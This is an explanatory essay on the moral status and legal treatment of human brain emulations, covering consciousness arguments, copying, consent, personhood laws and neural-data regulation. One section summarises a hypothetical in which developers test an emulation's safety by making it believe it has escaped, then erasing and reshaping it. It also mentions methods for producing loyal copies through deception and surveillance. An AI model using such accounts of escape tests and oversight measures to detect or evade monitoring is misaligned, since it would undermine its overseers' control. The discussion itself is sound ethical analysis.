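People who reject the first premise think moral status depends on being human, because of our species, our souls or our place in a human community. This view easily explains why newborns and people with severe brain damage matter as much as anyone else, but it less easily explains why it would be wrong to torture an intelligent alien.

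Those who accept the first premise still disagree about which features count. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe an unsettled debate over whether consciousness is necessary for moral status, sufficient for it, or neither. Bradley and Saad discuss some views on which having desires or acting on goals could be enough. On those views, an emulation that felt nothing might still have moral status, because it would pursue the same goals as the person it copied.

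Hardly anyone rejects the third premise, but some people might say that an emulation is relevantly different because its owner can restore it from a backup. Having a backup changes what harms an emulation, but it doesn't change whether harming it matters. For example, a person whose wounds healed overnight would still have a complaint against someone who stabbed them.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Biological theories of consciousness hold that only living things can have experiences, while functionalist theories hold that anything with the right internal organisation can. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness researchers, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they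 couldn't. Neither result is specifically about emulations, which resemble brains far more closely than other software does.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for the second premise comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he assumes the opposite and tries to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

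1. Suppose that a silicon copy of somebody's brain, with the same organisation, feels nothing. Call it Robot.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Do the same to a neighbouring neuron, and continue until only chips are left. The result is Robot.
3. Behaviour never changes along the way, because each chip does exactly what its neuron did.
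4. The person was conscious and Robot is not, so experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
5. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again could make a whole field of experience blink on and off. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it faded, somebody halfway through would be wrong about everything they felt. Chalmers imagines "Joe" at a basketball game, who raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and who complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. Joe is awake, attentive and rational, and still can't notice any of this.
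7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility rather than a proof. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) adds that people would stop doubting once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally. Emulation is unlikely to give them that experience, because the first human emulations will probably come from destructive scans of dead brains, with no partly artificial stage for people to see.

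Chalmers's argument relies on how strange it would be for a rational, conscious being to be so wrong about its own experience. It doesn't rely on Joe's testimony, which a sceptic can dismiss because the chips guarantee he will say nothing has changed, whether or not that is true. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that the fading is less strange if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole. If so, the argument is weaker, but somebody who thinks silicon can't feel anything still has to explain what happens to Joe.

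A more practical limit is that Chalmers's argument assumes perfect chips. Real emulations will leave things out, at least at first, and early ones may have the wrong update rules. The argument is much less useful for judging a model that reproduces most of a brain but gets the rest wrong, and those emulations are the most likely to suffer.

### Reasons to think an emulation would feel nothing

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a brain wouldn't produce a mind, just as a simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. He thought the brain's organisation could be copied with water pipes, and found it obvious that the pipes wouldn't understand anything.

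Chalmers replies that some properties survive simulation and others don't. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is only a matter of organisation. The storm example can't settle the question until we know whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Chalmers also thinks that a mind produced by pipes would be no more surprising than the fact that a hundred billion neurons produce one.

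Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a more specific objection. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Tononi measures this with a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, you work out how the system's present state constrains its past and future states, then find the way of cutting the system in two that changes those constraints least. Φ is the size of that change, so it is zero if the system can be cut without losing anything.

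Neurons in the cortex feed signals back to one another, so cutting the connections between any two parts would greatly change its activity. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the processor works through its tasks in turn. If 20,000 chips ran a human emulation, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons. The emulated neurons would affect one another in the software, but Φ depends on the physical circuits. Whatever software the machine runs, those circuits divide into many small systems with almost no Φ.

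Someone who accepts this theory can agree with Chalmers that Robot is conscious, since its chips are physically connected in the same way as the neurons they replaced, and still deny that an emulation on ordinary hardware is conscious. But Chalmers also describes a version in which a computer does the replaced neurons' work and communicates with the brain by radio. In that case, the theory seems to imply that the person's experience fades without their noticing, which Chalmers finds very implausible.

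The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found another problem with the theory. He showed that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Bradley and Saad find the case for the theory weak but don't rule it out. If it is true, an emulation might be conscious on brain-like hardware but not on ordinary chips, so its moral status would depend on the hardware running it as well as on the file.

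The third objection is that an emulated mind **lacks a living body**. Some philosophers and neuroscientists, including Anil Seth, think that feelings are tied to staying alive. Hunger, pain and fear help an animal keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within safe limits, and a computer has no such needs. Huaping Wang, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that consciousness depends on energy-using processes in one particular physical system, so copying the system's organisation cannot transfer it. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) also doubts that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences.

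If the brain needs signals from a heart, gut and skin, modellers can include them in the virtual body that an emulation needs anyway. If it needs bodily regulation, the model can regulate its virtual blood sugar too. The objection works only if consciousness requires real metabolism and a real risk of death, and nobody has explained why those would produce experience when an exact model of them would not. Chalmers makes a similar point about biology in general when he notes that we don't know how neurons can be conscious any more than we know how silicon could be.

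None of these objections comes close to showing that a faithful emulation would feel nothing. Bradley and Saad suggest it is reasonable to give a human emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests are at least comparable to an ordinary person's. Even a 1% risk is far higher than we let airlines or drinks companies impose on their customers.

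### Flies, mice and failed humans

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes the principle of analogy as a rule for acting under this uncertainty. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. He told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that one reason to drop this assumption would be electrical activity in the emulation that looked nothing like the real animal's.

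**A fly** is the easiest case, because laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to real insects. Eon's virtual fly also has a brain model that cannot learn, which is among much evidence against treating it as a fly. A better model would deserve more care, especially because a laboratory could run thousands of copies at once. At a minimum, researchers could avoid stimulating the neurons that detect heat or injury unless the experiment requires it.

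**An emulated mouse** is a harder case. In most rich countries, a scientist who wants to hurt a real mouse has to justify it to a committee. Under Sandberg's principle, pinching the tail of an emulated mouse would need the same justification. He suggests "virtual painkillers", which would block pain signals more completely than any drug. But mice also suffer from fear, isolation and boredom, and an emulated mouse that felt no pain would be useless for testing painkillers. *The Interests of Digital Minds* warns that rules for animals may not fit digital minds in every respect.

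The principle also makes it hard for a company to sell emulated mice to drug developers on the grounds that their brains respond just as real ones do, while telling an ethics committee that the same brains are too unrealistic to suffer. The better emulated mice can substitute for real ones in brain research, the weaker the moral case for using them instead.

Developers should worry most about **a failed human emulation**, which might be confused, permanently anxious or in pain, and unable to say so. Sandberg argues that if we may not pull the plug on a person in that condition, we may not do it to the emulation either. He foresees large numbers of emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. At $350 million a year each, a hundred such patients would cost $35 billion a year.

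Developers would be tempted to pause suffering emulations instead. The disks to hold an emulation's full state would cost less than $40,000. Pausing a suffering emulation seems better than leaving it running, and it resembles keeping a patient under anaesthetic until a surgeon is available. But it is a kindness only if somebody is working on a repair, since a project could otherwise store people it never intended to wake.

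The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would not let a project get that far. In a 2003 passage that Gizmodo quotes, he compares building early conscious machines to deliberately creating infants with severe mental disabilities for research. He writes that no ethics committee would allow that, but the machines would have no representative on the committee. His comparison is a good argument for getting animal emulations right first. It is less persuasive against ever emulating a human, since medicine also accepts some risk of terrible outcomes when a patient understands the risk and agrees to it.

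Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, separates two decisions that Sandberg's principle combines. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he first asks whether the evidence shows a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, meaning it can have good or bad experiences. If so, it is a "sentience candidate", and people should take precautions in proportion to the risk. He wants citizens' assemblies to decide what is proportionate, because experts have no special authority over how much a society should give up to avoid a possible harm. Birch also thinks precautions should be in place before the technology arrives, since rules take years to agree.

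He warns that a language model's talk about its feelings is poor evidence that it has any, because the model learned from people's descriptions of theirs. An emulation's behaviour could be better evidence. If modellers built it from measurements of neurons and it still flinched and avoided whatever had hurt it, imitation would be an unlikely explanation. Imitation would be a plausible explanation again if they had also trained it to behave like the animal, as Eon's leg controllers were trained to do. Regulators who want to know whether an emulation suffers would therefore need to know how its developers built and trained it.

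### Pausing, copying and deleting

Pausing an emulation needn't feel like anything to it, because it runs in separate steps and couldn't tell whether the next one came immediately or a year later. The harm comes from what it misses as its children grow up, its friends die and its skills go out of date. A prisoner loses much the same things but at least lives through the time. A thirty-year pause against someone's will would take away the life they had, though an overnight pause they agreed to seems harmless.

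Is deleting one of two copies of an emulation killing? Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that death is bad because it can involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. These usually come together, but emulation can separate them. An emulation that is destroyed and restored from last night's backup loses a day, which he calls a partial death.

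Supporters of emulation disagree about how bad it is to delete a copy. If every copy is a separate person from the start, deleting one is always killing. Kenneth Hayworth, one of the scientists who criticised Eon, has argued that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a copy might be acceptable if its memories survive elsewhere. On his view, the loss grows with the time since copying. Deleting a copy after an hour destroys an hour of memories, about as much as some sedatives do. Deleting it after ten years could destroy memories of a marriage, a career and friendships that the other copy never had.

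Memories can't be all that matters, though. Suppose a copy has existed for only an hour and begs to be left running. Deleting it would take away the future it wants for itself, even if its twin survived, just as killing a person is still murder if their identical twin lives. Deleting a running copy that objects should therefore count as killing. It is much less serious to delete a backup that has never run, because it has had no experiences of its own and there may be nobody yet to object.

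Backups don't solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad point out that saving more copies creates more beings that somebody may later destroy. A company that promised never to delete anyone would have to store every version forever, or decide which versions count as someone.

### Can the original consent for the copy?

A donor can agree to have their brain scanned and destroyed if they understand that the procedure may simply kill them. Whether they can also agree to what happens to the emulation seems to depend on whether it would be the same person as the donor.

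Chalmers describes a man called Dave whose brain is scanned without harm, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and his friends, which suggests that DigiDave is somebody new. If so, it is hard to see why DigiDave would be Dave if the scan had destroyed the original. People who think survival requires a living brain accept that he wouldn't be. Those who think it requires continuing memories and character tend to disagree. Others say that Dave survives as his closest successor, so he would survive as DigiDave only if BioDave didn't exist. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive a destructive upload, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

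Surveys show how divided people are:

| Who answered | Question | Would survive | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 biostasis practitioners, 2025 | Is emulation revival, with continuity of experience? | 73% | 23% |
| Cryonicists, 2023 | Would an emulation be you in the ways that matter? | about half | not given |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Is a teletransporter that destroys and rebuilds you survival or death? | 35% | 40% |

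The first result comes from *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, which also cites the other two. The survey went to 46 people who work on preserving bodies and brains, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. It asked what they thought of "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to count as revival, three leaned that way, one was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to. The respondents have staked their careers on revival, so the share who at least leaned towards yes (73%) is probably far higher than it would be among the public. It is more telling that almost a quarter of them don't think emulation would count as revival.

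Asking an emulation wouldn't settle whether it has moral status, because a faithful emulation would repeat its donor's opinion. One respondent noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too, while that of a doubter would be upset to learn it was an emulation.

Rules for consent can be set without settling whether an emulation is the same person as its donor, because in either case it must be able to refuse once it can speak for itself. If it is the same person, it can change its mind, as any volunteer in a medical trial can. If it is a new person, the donor has no more right to sign away its life than a parent has to sign a lifelong employment contract for a child.

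The donor's wishes matter most if the emulation can't speak. Before the scan, donors could write something like a patient's advance directive, saying whether a damaged copy should be run, paused or deleted. This works badly for generic emulations, which have no single donor.

Agreeing in advance to the deletion of a copy is another difficult case. Hanson's emulated surgeon might agree, before being copied, that one copy will work a shift and then be deleted. That copy would remember agreeing, which makes this consent much better than a stranger's consent on its behalf. But agreeing when you expect to survive is different from learning that you are the copy to be deleted, and a copy that changes its mind should be allowed to live.

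### Who gets a vote?

If an emulation has the moral status of a person, it has a strong claim to vote on the rules it lives under. But Sandberg pointed out to Live Science that if each copy had a vote, rich people could gain extra votes by copying themselves just before an election. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues more generally that digital minds with equal status could have extreme moral claims on everyone else because they can be copied so quickly.

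Giving all copies of a person one vote between them would stop people from copying themselves to gain votes, but it would be unfair to copies that had lived apart for decades and come to disagree. A waiting period looks better, and it could last 18 years, as it does for children. Running a copy for that long would cost over $6 billion at today's estimates, so few people would probably do it just to gain a vote. If running costs fell far enough, limits on copying might be the only way to protect elections. Whether any existing law would treat an emulation as a legal person is a separate question.

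### When safety and good treatment conflict

Developers would want to make sure a powerful new mind was safe before releasing it. Bradley and Saad argue that the obvious ways to do so would seriously wrong a mind with moral status. They illustrate this with a story set in 2080 about Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from scans of thousands of volunteers.

Emma begins as an average of all those brains and can barely think. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, and she goes through long periods that resemble dreaming or psychosis. When she becomes coherent, they make her believe she has escaped and watch what she does. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, change her and try again. They use fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts. Before renting her out, they also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change.

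Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying earlier versions, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. A developer would have to avoid or justify all ten, and show that it hadn't missed others. Emma might even suffer in ways no human can imagine.

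Simple fixes don't work well. Giving Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her pain wouldn't erase the wrong of causing it, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise wouldn't excuse punching her. Her consent can't justify the process either, because the engineers need to deceive her for their tests and the process shapes what she will agree to. Designing her to enjoy serving people would raise the question of whether she ever had a chance to form her own values. OpenMind couldn't easily justify going ahead by saying that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, because if every company reasoned that way, they would create the race they feared.

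The scale of the story is unrealistic on current estimates. Emma lives through about 10 million years in just under two years of testing. At five times human speed, that would take around a million copies of her and 20 billion chips, 500 times as many chips as the world was forecast to have at the end of 2026. But most of the wrongs OpenMind commits would still be wrong if it did them to one emulation for a week.

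Emma's origins matter more. She needs so much correction because she starts as an average of thousands of people. A good emulation of one adult would already have an education, a character and a record of past behaviour, so developers would have less reason to reshape it. The donor could also agree beforehand to some deceptive tests, as volunteers in psychology experiments do, and the developers could explain the deception afterwards, unless they had erased the emulation's memory of the test.

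The conflict returns if someone wants a staff of perfectly loyal copies. Shulman's method for producing one involves deception, surveillance and destruction, even if the original is a volunteer. These measures make the copies trustworthy to their owner, who would otherwise have to rely on the emulation's good character, as employers do with people.

Bradley and Saad think there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until somebody works out how to do it safely and ethically, which they don't claim is impossible. They suggest several policies, including a moratorium. They also see a trade-off between emulations and AI built from scratch. An emulation is more likely to have moral status, but we would recognise most of the ways we could hurt it. Developers could more easily doubt that a stranger kind of mind felt anything, and they would have less idea what to avoid if it did.

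## What do existing laws allow and forbid?

No country seems to have a law written for human emulations, so a developer would have to follow rules written for corpses, medical records, AI products and laboratory animals. Killing a donor by scanning them is a crime almost everywhere, but after a legal death very few rules limit what anyone may do with the scan. A running emulation would probably count as an AI product in the European Union. In the United States it would probably be property, and under Tennessee law no software is a person.

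### Scanning the donor

In most legal systems the victim's consent is no defence to homicide, so a living donor could not authorise a destructive scan. Some countries punish killing with consent less severely. In Germany, killing somebody at their own serious request carries six months to five years in prison, far less than murder.

A California appeals court ruled on a similar case in 1992. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted a cryonics organisation to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain, and he asked for legal protection for the people who would do it. The judges refused. They accepted that Donaldson could end his own life, but held that the state could still prosecute anyone who helped him and that only the legislature could change this.

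Assisted-dying laws are of limited help to companies that want to preserve customers' brains. More than ten US states let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults, but the patients have to take the drugs themselves. In 2018, Nectome planned to put terminally ill customers under general anaesthetic and pump preservative through their blood vessels. The company believed that California's law allowed this, but the plan seems to conflict with the statute, which expressly rules out lethal injection and active euthanasia.

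Canada looks more promising, because clinicians there may give the drug themselves and the Criminal Code refers only to "a substance" that causes death. A doctor could argue that a preservative qualifies. But the doctor would also have to meet provincial medical standards, and nobody seems to have tried this.

Brain-preservation organisations such as Sparks wait for legal death, which in the United States means that either circulation and breathing or all brain function has irreversibly stopped. Tissue begins to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply, so the team has to be close by to preserve the brain well. Cryonics organisations have accepted members who died by taking lawfully prescribed lethal drugs, partly because this makes the time of death predictable.

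The rules are much looser once the donor is dead. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, defines a human subject as "a living individual". Under this rule, researchers would need an ethics board's approval to implant electrodes and record from a future donor, but not to scan the same person's brain after death.

Every US state has some version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults leave their bodies to research and generally prevents relatives from overruling them. Orville Richardson, an Iowan, had arranged for the cryonics organisation Alcor to preserve his head, but his siblings buried him instead. In 2010 an appeals court ordered them to let Alcor exhume his body.

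Anatomical gift laws govern tissue, not information. Someone who donated their brain to science in 1995 may never have heard of emulation, but nothing in these laws would clearly stop a laboratory from scanning that brain and running an emulation of it. Britain's Human Tissue Act is stricter about consent, and researchers who use a dead person's tissue without it can go to prison, but the act doesn't regulate images of the tissue either.

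The ORF essay *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) compares brain recordings to encrypted messages that spies collect now in the hope of reading them later. Preserved brains fit the comparison better, since their owners may store them for decades before anyone can emulate them.

### Data from a dead brain

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution, through an amendment that requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical signals. The company stored his recordings, and he could not export them without paying. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.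 A living Chilean whose recordings ended up in an emulation could rely on that ruling, but it offers much less protection after death because the brain no longer has any activity to protect.

At least six US states have added "neural data" to their privacy laws. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four: California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Vermont followed in June 2026, and Delaware in September. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Vermont define neural data as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system. Montana's definition is wider but still centres on activity. A connectome records structure, so most of these definitions would not cover it, even if the donor were alive.

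Colorado's law comes closest to covering a brain scan. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) has a wider category of "biological data" that includes measurements of a person's "neural properties, compositions, or activities". But the category only applies when a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify somebody, and an emulation company wouldn't need to do that because it would already know whose brain it had.

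Small projects could also be exempt from state privacy laws because they handle too few people's data. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that Vermont's law, which takes effect in 2028, covers companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers or meet one of two other volume tests. A company that scanned one person would meet none of them. Delaware's amended law starts at 10,000 consumers, or 5,000 for companies that earn over a fifth of their revenue from selling personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Vermont also passed a separate act recognising rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought, but legislators removed everything enforceable from it. It directs the state's AI council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

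General privacy laws give the dead little protection. The EU's data protection regulation leaves the matter to national governments, and Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. American health-privacy rules apply for 50 years after death, but they bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A brain-preservation non-profit that provides no health care would usually not be covered.

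The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act, is the only American bill to mention models of the brain. It would give the Federal Trade Commission a year to report on brain data. The commission would have to recommend standards for "computational models of the brain" and consider separate consent for using people's data to build them, which is close to what an emulation donor would need. But the bill's definition of neural data again depends on measured activity, and the bill would not itself regulate any company. Three Democrats introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

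International standards are broader but don't bind anyone. In November 2025, more than 190 countries adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026). It covers data that can reveal mental states even if no brain device collected them. Its specific requests protect living users. They include bans on marketing to people in their sleep and on pressuring anyone to enhance their brain, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. A 2019 recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has the most useful wording because it defines personal brain data to include data about the brain's structure. Governments could apply that definition to a scan, but neither recommendation is clear about whether the person has to be alive.

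### Is a running emulation an AI system?

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect its surroundings. An emulated person answering questions would seem to qualify, because an emulation that read a contract and gave advice on it would be inferring by any ordinary meaning of the word. A lawyer could still object that the builders copied biology and never designed the system to infer anything, much as a weather model runs equations without being AI.

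The American federal definition, which the MIND Act borrows, is less clear because it covers machines that pursue "human-defined objectives", and an emulated person could argue that nobody defined their objectives.

Under the EU's AI Act, most of a developer's duties would depend on what the emulation was used for. An emulation that screened job applicants would be a high-risk system, so its human overseers would have to be able to interrupt it, for instance with a "stop" button. This rule is sensible for software that might malfunction, but here it would require the employer to have a way of halting an emulated human mind. The act protects people affected by AI systems, but not the systems themselves. It also exempts systems for military use and those that exist solely for scientific research, so it might not cover the first emulations at all.

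Stricter duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which regulators identify mainly by how much computation went into training them. The fairly detailed emulation described earlier performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would reach the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in

10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 7.1 million seconds, or about 83 days.

| Rule | Training threshold (operations) | Time for an emulation to run that many |
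|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 2 hours |
| EU presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 8 days |
| California and New York frontier-AI laws | 10²⁶ | 83 days |

None of those operations is training, because the donor's brain did the learning over a lifetime and the model behind this estimate can't form lasting memories. A developer could therefore run a human-level mind for years and report almost no training computation.

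A regulator might still reach the emulation in two ways. First, modellers would have to adjust the emulation until it matched recordings, and eight days of these test runs would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold if they counted as training. Second, an emulation with working update rules would keep altering its own synapses, so a regulator could argue that its training never stopped. But the more efficient software described earlier would stretch the 83 days to between two and eleven years. The European Commission has a better option, because it can also place a model in the top category for other reasons, including its abilities and number of users.

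By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that month that each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Any proposal whose coverage depended on training computation would have the same gap.

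A test of ability wouldn't necessarily close this gap. The Trump administration's voluntary framework is aimed at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. An emulated accountant would know far less than a leading language model and could easily fall short of that standard. It could still be a concern, for example because it was loyal to one owner or could suffer.

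### Would the law treat it as a person?

Many things that aren't human are already legal persons, including companies, cities and ships. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant theory among legal scholars, that a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Under a rival theory, personhood is a bundle, and a being could have some parts of it without others. Under either theory, a legislature could, for example, give an emulation the right not to be deleted without letting it vote.

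Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. Their legislators were mostly thinking about animals, rivers and chatbots, but some of the laws are worded broadly enough to include an emulated human.

| State | Wording | Status | Would it cover an emulated human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Law since 2022 | Probably |
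| Utah | No legal personhood for AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories | Law since 2024 | Probably |
| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and machines | Law since April 2026 | Almost certainly |
| North Dakota | A general definition of "person", with no ban | Law since 2023 | Unclear |
| Ohio | No personhood for software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Bill | Almost certainly |
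| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons | Stalled in the Senate in 2026 | Depends on how it defines AI |

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars legal personhood for artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, but an emulation's lawyers could argue that neither term covers their client. The statute leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined, so they could say that a copied human mind isn't artificial. They could also say that a thinking, talking being isn't an "inanimate object". They would struggle to argue that an emulation is a human being, because the statute defines one as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The case for an embryo would be easier to make. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Utah's declared policy is that unborn children have the same right to life as people who have been born.

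Tennessee's law leaves much less room for emulations, because an emulation is, among other things, a software program. The sponsors said they were worried about AI chief executives and chatbots on ballots. An earlier draft of their bill would have defined a "natural person" as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate replaced that definition with the shorter list of exclusions, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The final version became law in April, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

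The Ohio bill is the most detailed. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, no AI system could marry, run a company or own property, and Ohio would declare all of them "nonsentient" for every legal purpose. Evidence that an emulation was suffering would make no difference. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) surveyed nine such laws and bills and found that none expires or requires legislators to look again as the science develops. (It lists North Dakota's law as a ban, but Liebman shows that legislators took the ban out before passing it.)

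A later legislature can repeal these laws, and a court might strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued Utah, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the state's law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

State law can't override the federal constitution either, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery without saying who it protects. In 2012 a federal judge in California ruled that it protects only persons, so it doesn't cover the orcas at SeaWorld. An emulation that remembered a human life and asked in English to be released would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff than an orca. But courts have been cautious. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to free an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo, and judges in such cases often say that legislatures should decide. Liebman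 thinks judges should stop deferring to legislatures, because legislators passed the Idaho and Utah laws partly in response to false stories about what animal and nature campaigners want.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood that companies have from the legal identity of an individual. Under existing law, someone could set up a company to own an emulation's computers and sign its contracts. But the owners could sell the company or wind it up, so this arrangement would protect the emulation only while they wanted it to.

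### Who would own it?

An emulation that is not legally a person would belong to whoever owns the scan, the software and the computers. The donor's family would have a weak claim. California's Supreme Court held in 1990 that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the valuable cell line that researchers had made from his spleen, although he could sue his doctor for not telling him about the research.

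Copyright might not protect the scan very well, because American copyright doesn't cover facts, and a connectome is a set of facts about a brain. A developer would rely more on secrecy and contracts. Even if the emulation had a mind, an employee who smuggled it out on disks would be guilty of stealing trade secrets, not kidnapping. A hacker who deleted it would be guilty of damaging property, but its owner could legally delete it.

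In the comedy series *Upload*, as JURIST (2021) describes it, companies can edit, slow down or delete dead people's minds depending on their membership plan and whether they have paid. Current contract law would allow much of that if the donor had signed the terms. The emulation couldn't sue over a breach, so the donor would need to appoint a living person or an institution to do so. The emulation couldn't inherit money either, but the donor could leave money in trust to pay for the computers. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could try to sell the scan.

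A dead person's relatives might have more control over the voice of that person's emulation than the emulation itself would. Tennessee gives every individual a property right in their name, voice and likeness, which heirs can inherit, according to the law firm Orrick. The heirs could sue a company that used the emulation to advertise something in the dead person's voice.

### Could a government take control?

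In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could make a company withdraw an AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

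Lawfare reports that no government had used export controls this way before. The controls normally govern transfers of technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching them to cover mere use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the rules fit the case poorly, partly because the Trump administration had cancelled a rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order came soon after the White House had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide whether the order was legal.

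Export law would fit an emulation better than an AI model hosted on an American server in one respect. Sending the emulation's file abroad would be a transfer of technology in the ordinary sense, whereas chatting with the hosted model may not be. When the Commerce Department asked in 2018 which emerging technologies it should control, its list of examples already included "brain modelling" and brain-computer interfaces.

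The precedent is weaker in another respect. The order shut Anthropic's models down because the company had huge numbers of users it couldn't identify. An emulation project might have only a few hundred staff and no outside users. It could remove its foreign staff and carry on, and export controls would give officials no obvious way to stop the remaining Americans. Export controls also give the government no right to the emulation file. To run the emulation itself, the government would have to buy the file, get a new law passed, or take the file as private property and pay compensation. If a court ever recognised the emulation as a person, the government could not take it as property, just as it could not take the donor.

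### Organoids, animals and emulated mice

Rules for living neural tissue are more developed, but many of them are voluntary. Scientists around the world follow guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. These allow most work on neural organoids without special review, but forbid placing an embryo made of human and animal cells in the womb of a woman or a great ape. Universities, journals and funders can require researchers to follow the guidelines, but the society itself cannot punish anyone who ignores them.

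The United States restricts this kind of research mainly through federal funding. The National Institutes of Health won't pay for experiments that put human stem cells into very early monkey embryos, or for breeding animals whose eggs or sperm might come from human cells. Since 2015 it has also declined to fund work that puts human stem cells into other very early vertebrate embryos. A privately funded company can do all of this unless state law or its own rules forbid it.

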